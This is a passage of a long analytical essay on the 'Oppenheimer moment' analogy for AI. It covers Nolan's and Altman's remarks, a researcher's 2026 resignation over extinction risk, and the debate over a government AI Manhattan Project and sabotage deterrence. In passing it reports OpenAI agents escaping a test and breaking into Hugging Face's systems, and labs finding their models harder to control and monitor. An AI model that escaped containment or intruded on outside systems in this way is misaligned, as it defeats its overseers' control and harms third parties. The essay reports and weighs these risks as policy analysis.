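Nolan's own view of AI was rather different from what the headlines suggested. At the New York preview he complained that companies had spent fifteen years talking about algorithms without taking responsibility for what the algorithms did. He found this "terrifying" when applied to AI, because AI systems would end up in charge of nuclear weapons and people would then pretend that the system was separate from whoever had programmed and used it. He connected this with the Hollywood strikes, in which writers and actors were fighting the studios over AI and other issues. In both cases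 he wanted people held accountable for what they do with their tools.

Nolan had gone further in an interview with *Wired* some weeks earlier. He said the bomb was "not the same" as AI but was the best analogy for unleashing a technology without thinking. We Got This Covered's *'It can alleviate people of responsibility for their actions'* quotes at length his reservation that if people accept that AI is all-powerful, they also accept that it can relieve them of responsibility for what they do with it. He thought the biggest danger was that people would attribute "godlike characteristics" to AI and stop holding themselves responsible.

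Nolan made the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" famous, but the researchers who use it usually fear that AI will become nearly all-powerful, and Nolan thinks that talking this way is itself the danger. A person can hold both positions, but only with care. If a company releases a system that then acts in ways nobody ordered, the company is still answerable for having released it, just as someone who lets a tiger out is answerable for what the tiger does. Nolan's warning applies to people who talk about the power of an AI system without mentioning who released it.

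Nolan did not offer his film as a lesson about AI. It does not come up in Mecklin's interview with him, where Nolan says that he doesn't make films to send a message and that anyone who finds simple answers in Oppenheimer's story is ignoring parts of it.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* that the United States had ignored Oppenheimer's calls to contain nuclear weapons and had "fired the starting gun" for an arms race. Congress, he wrote, had a short time to avoid doing the same with AI. He wanted it to start with his own bills, including one to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons. Unlike many people who use the analogy, Markey said exactly what he wanted done and by whom, but he moved the responsibility from scientists to legislators.

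### Altman's Oppenheimer

No AI executive has had more to do with Oppenheimer than Sam Altman, and he started it himself. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, a *New York Times* editor asked him to recommend a favourite book, and he chose *American Prometheus*. The biography now has a prominent place in the library at OpenAI's headquarters, according to Znews, which carries an account by a writer who asked Altman whether Oppenheimer was his hero. Altman only smiled. He admitted that the two of them share a birthday, but said that other people had noticed it. (When the *New York Times* profiled him in March 2023, it was Altman who pointed this out.)

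In that profile Altman used Oppenheimer chiefly as a measure of ambition. He described the building of the bomb as a project "on the scale of" OpenAI, a remark that an essay in Alta called as terrifying as anything in Nolan's film. He also paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. If that were true, nobody would be to blame for developing it.

The day after *Oppenheimer* opened, Sam Altman posted that he had hoped it would "inspire a generation of kids to be physicists" but that it had "really missed the mark". The full post, reproduced by LatestLY, added that he thought *The Social Network* had managed this for startup founders. Elon Musk replied, "Indeed." People made fun of Altman for weeks. 4gravitons' *Why You Might Want to Inspire Kids to Be Physicists* (2023) called it a bit unrealistic to expect inspiration from a man who builds an immensely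 destructive weapon, sees the world plunge into paranoia and is hounded for it. Altman's example is more interesting than his critics allowed, because *The Social Network* inspired founders despite its unflattering portrait of Mark Zuckerberg, showing that a cautionary tale can recruit people. But Altman had kept Oppenheimer's biography on show, so he might have been expected to mention the film's warning too.

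In September 2023 *New York* magazine ran a long profile under the headline "Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age". In it Altman said people were right to fear AI and that he would try to slow the revolution down as much as he could. He then shrugged and said he could lie and claim that it was possible to stop it completely, but he left the next sentence unfinished. The magazine reposted the profile on Instagram in January 2026, and To Vima's *Είναι ο Σαμ Αλτμαν ο Οπενχάιμερ της εποχής μας;* (2026) went through the replies, which were mostly hostile. One reader wrote that Oppenheimer at least had qualms about how people used his inventions, while Altman showed no capacity for ordinary empathy. Instagram comments are poor evidence of public opinion, but they do show that these readers associated Oppenheimer with remorse and saw none in Altman.

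By then Altman had given a more sober answer. At a lunch in New York in December 2025, somebody asked him whether he felt like Oppenheimer. According to a Reuters account that NDTV carried, he said that AI would "transform the trajectory of human history" and that he felt the weight of responsibility, but he did not say what the responsibility required of him.

Altman also still enjoyed the physics. Forbes India's *Sam Altman*, a profile from early 2026, describes him waving a Geiger counter over a rod of depleted uranium on his desk. He told the magazine that people had made an atomic bomb a couple of decades after theorising that it was possible, "just a crazy, fast thing". Less than seven years actually passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima.

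In October 2026 *Vanity Fair* asked Altman how he would like history to remember him, and his answer no longer mentioned Oppenheimer. He hoped people would see AI as something like fire or electricity, and as "something that people were given" rather than something that happened to them. The interviewer said this sounded like Prometheus. "Closer to that than other things you could come up with for sure," Altman replied, as quoted in *Sam Altman Thinks He's the Prometheus of Silicon Valley* (Yildirim, 2026). He contrasted himself with people in Silicon Valley who wanted to keep AI for "a small priesthood", and said society would have to accept some fairly severe cyberattacks in exchange for openly available models.

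Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026) notes that the head of OpenAI began by rejecting the question, saying that thinking of oneself as the main character was a toxic way to live. He also said that OpenAI had held back a model, Astra 6.1, because it was too risky to release as planned. That is an example of acting before harm occurs, and it is more useful than remarks about the weight of responsibility.

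Still, over eleven years Altman has used Oppenheimer to talk about scale, speed, inevitability and inspiration. He has used him to talk about responsibility only once, when somebody asked him directly. Although Altman has long known the story, he has evidently not drawn the conclusion from it that people like Joy did.

### Coxon's resignation and the alarm of September 2026

The conclusion came instead from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher little known outside the industry. He had studied mathematics and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly, writing that they were rushing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling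 with our lives".

People were already nervous. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 September, OpenAI launched its Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", moments after admitting that it was finding its systems harder to control and monitor.

Coxon's thread comes close to stating the argument from responsibility. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that many senior figures who spoke carefully to the press told him their fears in private. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* adds that he knew his departure would not slow the race, but meant to add one more insider's voice.

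Coxon also tried to explain why people who believe this keep working. He thought that many at OpenAI had never really taken in the risk, which is close to what Günther Anders meant by the Promethean gap. He thought that people at Anthropic understood it well, but expected every competitor to behave irresponsibly and concluded that they had better get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should be launching from a private company's internal chat. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes his closing appeal to researchers still in the laboratories. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind, and whether they would keep their heads down because it was happening anyway or use the moment to demand different conditions.

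Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure on it, and that he thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had found its efforts sincere, according to a summary in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He now believed that no company could build AGI responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

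Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here," and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but admitted it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get there. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had also worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50 percent. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, offered to give up a fortune in company shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, apologised to members of the public who were only now finding out.

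Such numbers matter to the argument from responsibility, whatever their worth as forecasts, because they show what the builders believe. Nobody at Anthropic can later claim not to have known about the risk. Stanciuc sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. In her reading, Coxon decided that this reasoning did not justify continuing to work, and Hubinger decided that it did.

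The magazine Nautilus began its report with Oppenheimer's memory of the line "Now I am become Death" and said that AI scientists "seem to be having their own Oppenheimer moment". It found the closest likeness in the race between developers, since American companies fear each other and China much as the Manhattan Project's scientists feared Germany. It also thought Coxon, Hubinger and Irving were among the first to put a ten-year limit on such warnings. That is doubtful, since Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar worries, co-wrote a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone by 2030.

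The Reuters account also compared AI to the bomb, reporting that some safety advocates and researchers thought humanity had not faced its own end so seriously since the invention of nuclear weapons. It quoted Joe Benton, another researcher who had recently left Anthropic, as saying there was "no way to oversee" the models at the scale of current training.

In South Korea, the newspaper editor Cho drew on an early scene in the film Oppenheimer, in which Bohr warns the young Oppenheimer that "you can lift the stone without being ready for the snake that's revealed". Cho wrote that the stone was already turning over. He also borrowed Truman's line about machines being centuries ahead of morals, presenting it as a reaction to the first nuclear test. Truman did write it on the day of the Trinity test, but he had spent that afternoon driving through the ruins of Berlin and may not have had the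 bomb in mind. Cho asked who should assess the risks of AI, whether the existing safeguards were enough and who would be responsible for an accident, and he complained that no Korean policymaker seemed determined to find out.

### Which Oppenheimer to follow

Oppenheimer had to make several decisions, though an "Oppenheimer moment" sounds like only one. An AI researcher who wanted to follow his example would need to know which decision to copy.

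| When | What Oppenheimer did | What copying him would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–43 | Agreed to direct Los Alamos, for fear of a German bomb | Join a leading AI company before somebody worse wins |
| May 1945, Germany beaten | Kept going | Carry on after the original reason has gone |
| June 1945 | Advised the government that he saw no acceptable alternative to military use | Support the release |
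| 1945–46 | Campaigned for international control | Lobby for a treaty once the system is in use |
| 1949 | Advised against building the hydrogen bomb | Oppose the next and more powerful system |
| 1951 | Dropped his opposition when a good design appeared | Give way when the work becomes interesting enough |

Only the 1949 entry clearly fits the advice to act before the work is finished, and Oppenheimer changed his mind two years later. He was explaining that change to the 1954 hearing when he made his remark about things that are "technically sweet".

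Oppenheimer's remorse is less straightforward than the film's admirers suppose. As evidence of it, Cho quotes a sentence from a November 1945 speech in which Oppenheimer said the physicists had made "a most terrible weapon". In the same speech he called it an evil thing by the standards of the world he had grown up in, but he also answered the question of whether science was good for humanity with an emphatic yes. Two weeks earlier he had told his colleagues at Los Alamos that a scientist cannot stop such a thing, because a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works. In 1947 he said the physicists had "known sin". When reporters in Tokyo asked him about it in 1960, he said he did not regret his part in the technical success of the bomb. He said he did feel bad, but no worse that night than the night before.

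Oppenheimer felt guilt, at least at times, but he never disowned the work. Markey called his satisfaction with his wartime service "misplaced". Nautilus noted that he spoke out only after the bombs fell, and that he had helped plan how to drop them for the greatest effect.

Supporters of the comparison can answer that they present Oppenheimer as a warning, not a model. He shows what happens when a brilliant and decent person puts off arguing about what to do with a technology until after it works. This is a good answer, and it preserves the argument from responsibility, which never depended on Oppenheimer having behaved well. But a worried researcher can then learn from his example only what to avoid.

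Examples of what to do have to come from people less famous than Oppenheimer. In June 1945 Szilard and other scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to make a bomb. He had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Coxon is much more like Rotblat than like Oppenheimer, but he had the large advantage of being able to explain himself publicly the same evening.

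Hubinger fits Oppenheimer's position better, as a senior scientist who knows what the work might lead to and stays inside, hoping to do more good there than outside. He has already spoken more frankly in public than Oppenheimer could during the war. Whether he is right to stay depends on whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be without him, which he can't learn from Oppenheimer's biography.

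## The view that the Manhattan Project is a model for AI

When Jacob Coxon resigned, he said that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build superintelligence. Some people agree with him about that but, unlike him, conclude that the US government should build it. They regard the Manhattan Project as a success to repeat.

### The case for a national project

The argument is that if superintelligence would give its owner a large military lead, the United States must not let China build it first, and American restraint would not stop China from trying. Szilard and Einstein reasoned much the same way about Germany in 1939. They overestimated how far Germany would get, but their worry was sensible given what they knew at the time.

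Advocates then argue that companies cannot do the job alone, and security is their best example. A spy who copies an AI model's weights has the working model, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors after its spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb. The investor Marc Andreessen argued, according to Fortune (2024), that if AGI is like the atomic bomb, then American AI companies have the security of Swiss cheese. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, judges that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all of the leading American laboratories. No company can vet its staff as an intelligence agency does, or defend a data centre against a foreign air force.

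The state can also supply electricity and money on a scale that companies may not be able to match. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make suppliers fill government orders first, including orders for chips and power equipment. Congress can spend hundreds of billions of dollars without expecting a profit.

Advocates use the history to show that all this can work, since the American bomb effort went from a slow-moving committee to two kinds of atomic bomb in less than four years. They claim that a government can become quick when it is frightened enough, even if governments are usually slow.

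### From Altman's email to a recommendation to Congress

The earliest well-known proposal did not involve the government. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against him. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field, pay them as a start-up would, and have a nonprofit hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December.

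Altman took two ideas from the wartime project, gathering talent in one place and beating a rival, with Google in place of Germany. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, summarises a *New Yorker* report that two years later, in 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and used this to argue for government funding. The agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official called his claim a sales pitch.

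Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. His article *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023) appeared in the *New York Times* four days after Nolan's film opened. He quoted Oppenheimer's remarks about "technically sweet" problems and about physicists having known sin, but he ended with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt as a model of scientists urging a government to act. He accepted that people had reason to fear advanced AI, and he wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, military networks and air traffic control. But he thought halting development would be misguided, because America's adversaries would carry on. He criticised engineers who would happily optimise advertisements but refused to write software for the Marines. He acknowledged that Palantir had a stake in the debate.

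Karp made the proposal explicit in February 2025, in an extract from *The Technological Republic*, his book with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. They called on the United States and its allies to launch "a new Manhattan Project" without delay, by which they meant AI for the battlefield, such as swarms of drones that find and kill their own targets. They pointed out that the Pentagon had requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 percent of a proposed budget of $886 billion. This is mostly an argument about what the Pentagon should buy. It could be right even if nobody ever builds AGI, and a bigger drone budget would not require a laboratory like Los Alamos.

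Samuel Hammond, an economist, wanted the same kind of organisation for nearly the opposite purpose. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, he proposed that companies with security clearance should do the riskiest research under government supervision, and that every AI company under American jurisdiction should have to disclose research above a certain level of risk. He noted that the first serious plan for international control of atomic energy grew out of the Manhattan Project. His proposal illustrates that concentrating AI research under the state need not mean a race, though nobody has yet tried to fund such a project at wartime scale.

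Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest statement of the view in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone liked it or not. He compared this with Covid. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than 10 percent of national output.

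Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, rather than be nationalised outright. The government might treat them as the Pentagon treats Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. Besides the risk of spying, he gave several reasons why this was better than leaving the work to the companies.

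- **Command.** He expected superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democracies do not let chief executives own those. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote.
- **Safety.** Competing start-ups will each be tempted to skip precautions. A merged project with a clear lead could spend some of that lead on solving safety problems before going further.
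- **Allies and rivals.** Only a government can make treaties. He wanted an alliance like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb. Other countries would get a share of the benefits if they gave up superintelligence projects of their own.

Aschenbrenner did not want to copy everything about the Manhattan Project, which had been kept secret even from the vice-president. He thought Congress should know about the AI project and the Senate should confirm the people in charge. He also admitted that he wasn't confident the government would run it well.

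His forecast is not yet due, but parts of it can be compared with events. He expected a frightening demonstration of AI, perhaps of autonomous hacking, and something like that happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the leading companies have not merged and still compete fiercely. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts most of his premises about the technology and disputes only the inference that the security services must take over. That inference seems the right one to dispute, because the United States has long relied on private companies for chips, satellites and most of its weapons without running the companies itself. The claim of inevitability is also important to his argument, because if a state project is coming anyway, the only sensible advice is to start early. But people who call it inevitable may help to bring about a project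 that could have been avoided.

The proposal reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies national priority. The commission defined AGI to include systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

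Two of the commissioners defended the plan to Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken said that the work would go to industry under contract, as in the Manhattan Project, but that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Contractors did employ nearly all of the people who built the bomb. When Axios asked him about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, which doesn't address whether anyone could control it.

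Kuiken argued for hurrying because Americans should expect to be surprised by how advanced China was and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. China may well be further ahead than it looks, but this reasoning can never be proved wrong, because even an absence of evidence counts as a reason to hurry. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that Chinese policy puts long-term development first and that Silicon Valley, not China, is pursuing superintelligence. Advocates can reply that the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has said that AGI is its goal. But a company's ambition is not a state crash programme, which is what the physicists of 1939 feared from Germany.

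### The Genesis Mission

In the spring of 2025 the US Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that the Manhattan Project created, began posting on social media that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win. On 24 November President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to turn the slogan into policy.

In the opening section of his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump declared that the country was in a race for global dominance in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". ExecutiveGov reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme at the launch.

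The rest of the order is about something more modest. Wright's department must build a computing platform, the American Science and Security Platform, that brings together its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models trained on that data. AI agents would use it to test hypotheses and automate research, in some cases by directing robotic laboratories. The order set these deadlines:

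| Days after signing | Date | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers available |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
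| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |

The order has no budget, and its main commitments depend on "available appropriations", meaning money that Congress has voted or may vote later. It also does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The goal, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to double the productivity and impact of American research.

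In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments for the mission and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 challenges. These are real steps, but the peak year of the Manhattan Project took a share of the economy that would now come to about $122 billion, roughly 380 times the sum in that first announcement. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the laboratories already own some of the world's fastest computers.)

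The Genesis Mission resembles a crash programme in some ways. One department is in charge, the deadlines are short, and the order requires secure computers and vetted users. But the Congressional Research Service concluded in 2009 that a single goal and a single customer helped to explain the Manhattan Project's success, and the Genesis Mission has 26 goals and many customers. The AI companies take part as partners and keep their own projects. The mission is best understood as a programme for using AI in science. Congress has not yet acted on the commission's recommendation.

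### How large a training run the money would buy

The research group Epoch AI has estimated what a project like the one the commission wanted could do. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get*, assume that the US government starts the project, combines the private sector's AI chips, and spends as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They also assume that politicians support it throughout. They do not recommend or predict such a project.

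Berg and Ho's measure is the number of arithmetical operations used to train one model. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US output, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Apollo's peak share of 0.8 percent would be $244 billion. They base their calculation on the Apollo figure, sustained for three years.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Spending per year | $244 billion |
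| Fraction that goes on hardware | 0.8 |
| Three years of purchases, with chips 30% better value each year (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | 3.99 |
| Operations per second that a dollar buys | 22 billion |
| Length of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
| Fraction of the chips' top speed achieved in practice | 0.4 |
| Gain from using less precise arithmetic | 2 |
| **Total operations** | **about 1.2 × 10²⁹** |

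As a check, they projected the sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and assumed that one project got nearly all the American hardware. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and they thought a national project could reach it by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than on the existing trend.

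The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not think this would stop the project, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim it. They were less sure about the supply of chips and the time needed for engineering. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might both prompt the project and cut off its supplies. Engineers also need time for trial runs before a very large one, whatever the budget. The calculation depends on three years of purchases, and nobody started a national project in 2025, so the 2027 date no longer applies to one.

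The name "Manhattan Project" is also inexact, because the estimate uses the budget of the Apollo program, which took a larger share of national output. With the Manhattan Project's share, the first calculation gives about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, still about 2,800 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

The figures weaken the claim that only the state can supply the money. Berg and Ho projected that American spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year without a government project, so private companies were already on course to spend roughly what Apollo cost as a share of the economy. The government would mainly add consolidation. Putting all the chips into one project would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five, even with no new money, and bring progress forward by about a year. That is a real gain for anyone who wants speed, though far less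 than Groves achieved, since Oak Ridge would not have existed without him. It is also a gain only in computing power, and if AGI needs what Ord calls insight, a bigger run may cost more without providing it.

### Whether the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, the most careful reply to the advocates, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept nearly all of the advocates' premises. They agree that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed enemy, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They then ask what such a government would do if it learned that its rival was close to building superintelligence.

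China would have good reason to attack. A superintelligence that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons would leave China at America's mercy, so a limited strike on American data centres, by hacking or with conventional missiles, might look like the lesser risk. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid such an attack.

1. China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no race to win.
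2. The United States might keep its progress secret. But the project would need enormous data centres, and its use of electricity, its suppliers and the movements of its researchers would give it away.
3. China might hold off because it expected to win. But then the race would be close, and the Americans would have no lead to spend on safety.

The last of these is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument, because his case for safety depends on a comfortable lead. Spying adds to the problem, since China keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to strike if they can't.

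Even without a war, the United States would have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the advocates' own premise makes a loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. If AI improved gradually, rivals would catch up or step in before anyone had a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore requires a sudden leap in ability, which would give researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control.

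Success would create a danger at home, because whoever commands a system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat Congress and the courts. Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that laws, norms and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it for centuries. This is a fair point about armies, which consist of people who can refuse, but an AI system will refuse an illegal order only if somebody has built it to. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone would do that properly in a secret and hurried project.

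Advocates often reply that the race is bad but unavoidable. They are treating it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, a state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
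| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

A state that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, since 10 is better than 2. If it is sure its rival will race, it should race, since 1 is better than 0. If it is unsure, the choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11 percent. This fits the claim in *The Manhattan Trap* that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep the peace.

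However, the result depends heavily on the zero in that table. An advocate of racing would say that living at China's mercy is far worse than that. With −100 in place of the 0, a state should hold back only if it is about 93 percent sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the payoff when both sides race should also fall, since one of them will lose and both may die. Lowering that payoff to −50 still leaves the threshold at about 86 percent. Their distinction between the two dilemmas is right and useful, but it does not show that weak inspections are enough.

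Strong inspections would have to show whether a state is complying without revealing its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that this requirement rules out arms control for AI in general, because civilian and military AI look alike and spread throughout the economy. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise by its exceptionally large data centres, unless researchers learn to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing. But companies already train commercial models in exceptionally large data centres, and some of those companies say they are aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish permitted commercial models from a banned superintelligence project, possibly in the same data centre.

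*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States win the race first and then share the benefits with countries that give it up. The history of 1946 suggests that such an offer may fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One lesson it reports is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

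### Whether rivals would sabotage it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) singles out the commission's recommendation as a dangerous mistake. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. It would be hard to accuse them of wanting America to lose, since they favour military AI, American chip factories and tight controls on who gets the chips.

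They picture the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, whose declared purpose is to dominate the world. It would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. They think China would not wait for the result, because China would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of their superintelligence or lost it.

China's spies could find out how the project worked, and its hackers could then covertly sabotage the training so that the finished model performed poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, China could openly attack the cooling systems or power stations, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten other targets. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and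 China could sabotage the site during construction.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power refrains from a bid for superintelligence because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. They think this standoff already exists and want governments to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on how each kind of attack might escalate and by keeping data centres away from cities. They have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, since a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. They differ most on this point from Katzke and Futerman, who think fear of a race could make an agreement hold with little enforcement.

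*Superintelligence Strategy* also describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, but no government is publicly known to have sabotaged one to stop superintelligence. Perhaps rival governments don't yet believe the companies, or can't tell which training run is the dangerous one. Either way, the threat of sabotage can't deter much until everyone knows what would trigger it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the scheme needs changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his critique.

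Advocates of a national project can reasonably reply that if China would attack anybody who came close to superintelligence, it would attack a company in California just as readily, and the company has no air defences. On this view, the threat of sabotage is a reason to involve the state. The reply works if somebody is going to build superintelligence regardless, but it does not justify the commission's version, in which the government announces a race to a decisive technology before it has a lead. Such an announcement would give a rival both a target and a reason to attack it. The Genesis Mission carries much less of this risk, because few governments would start a war over a platform for materials science.

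### Secrecy and the conscription of science

Eric Ross objects to using the Manhattan Project as a model. In *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a Common Dreams article replying to the Energy Department's posts, he calls the wartime project a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science. He says secrecy bred fear and suppressed the scientists' dissent, and that the work continued after the German threat used to justify it was gone. He thinks today's developers have less excuse, since there is no world war and the warnings about AI are public. He wants a global effort to democratise and demilitarise technology instead.

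Ross judges the people of 1942 a little harshly, since they could not know that Germany would fail to build a bomb. But he is right that the project outlived its purpose, which is a weakness of crash programmes. An organisation with a huge budget and a deadline is hard to stop once the reason for it disappears. If Chinese plans for AGI turned out to be as limited as Germany's plans for a bomb, an American AGI project would probably continue too.

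Aschenbrenner himself expects researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, so "conscription" may not be an exaggeration. Such rules could drive away the people the project most needs. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on refugees from enemy countries, but a government that fears Chinese spies might find it hard to welcome Chinese researchers in the same way.

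The advocates' best answer on secrecy is that the leading AI companies already keep their main methods secret, so a government project would not be replacing open science. The companies' executives answer to shareholders, or to boards that the executives may be able to replace. The leaders of a government project would at least answer to elected officials, especially if the Senate confirmed them. That would be a clear improvement on 1942, when Congress was funding a project it knew almost nothing about.

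But senators would still depend on what the project's leaders chose to tell them, and outside researchers could not check whether its systems were safe. A researcher with a security clearance who reached Coxon's conclusion could resign, as Rotblat did, but might go to prison for explaining why.

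## The view that the comparison flatters AI companies

Jacob Coxon and advocates of a national AI project disagree about what to do next, but both treat building advanced AI as a historic undertaking on the scale of the bomb. Several critics think this alone gives the companies too much credit. Comparing a chief executive to Oppenheimer is a compliment, even when it is meant as a warning. The critics object to different parts of the comparison, and the facts support some of their objections much better than others.

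### Oppenheimer or Frankenstein

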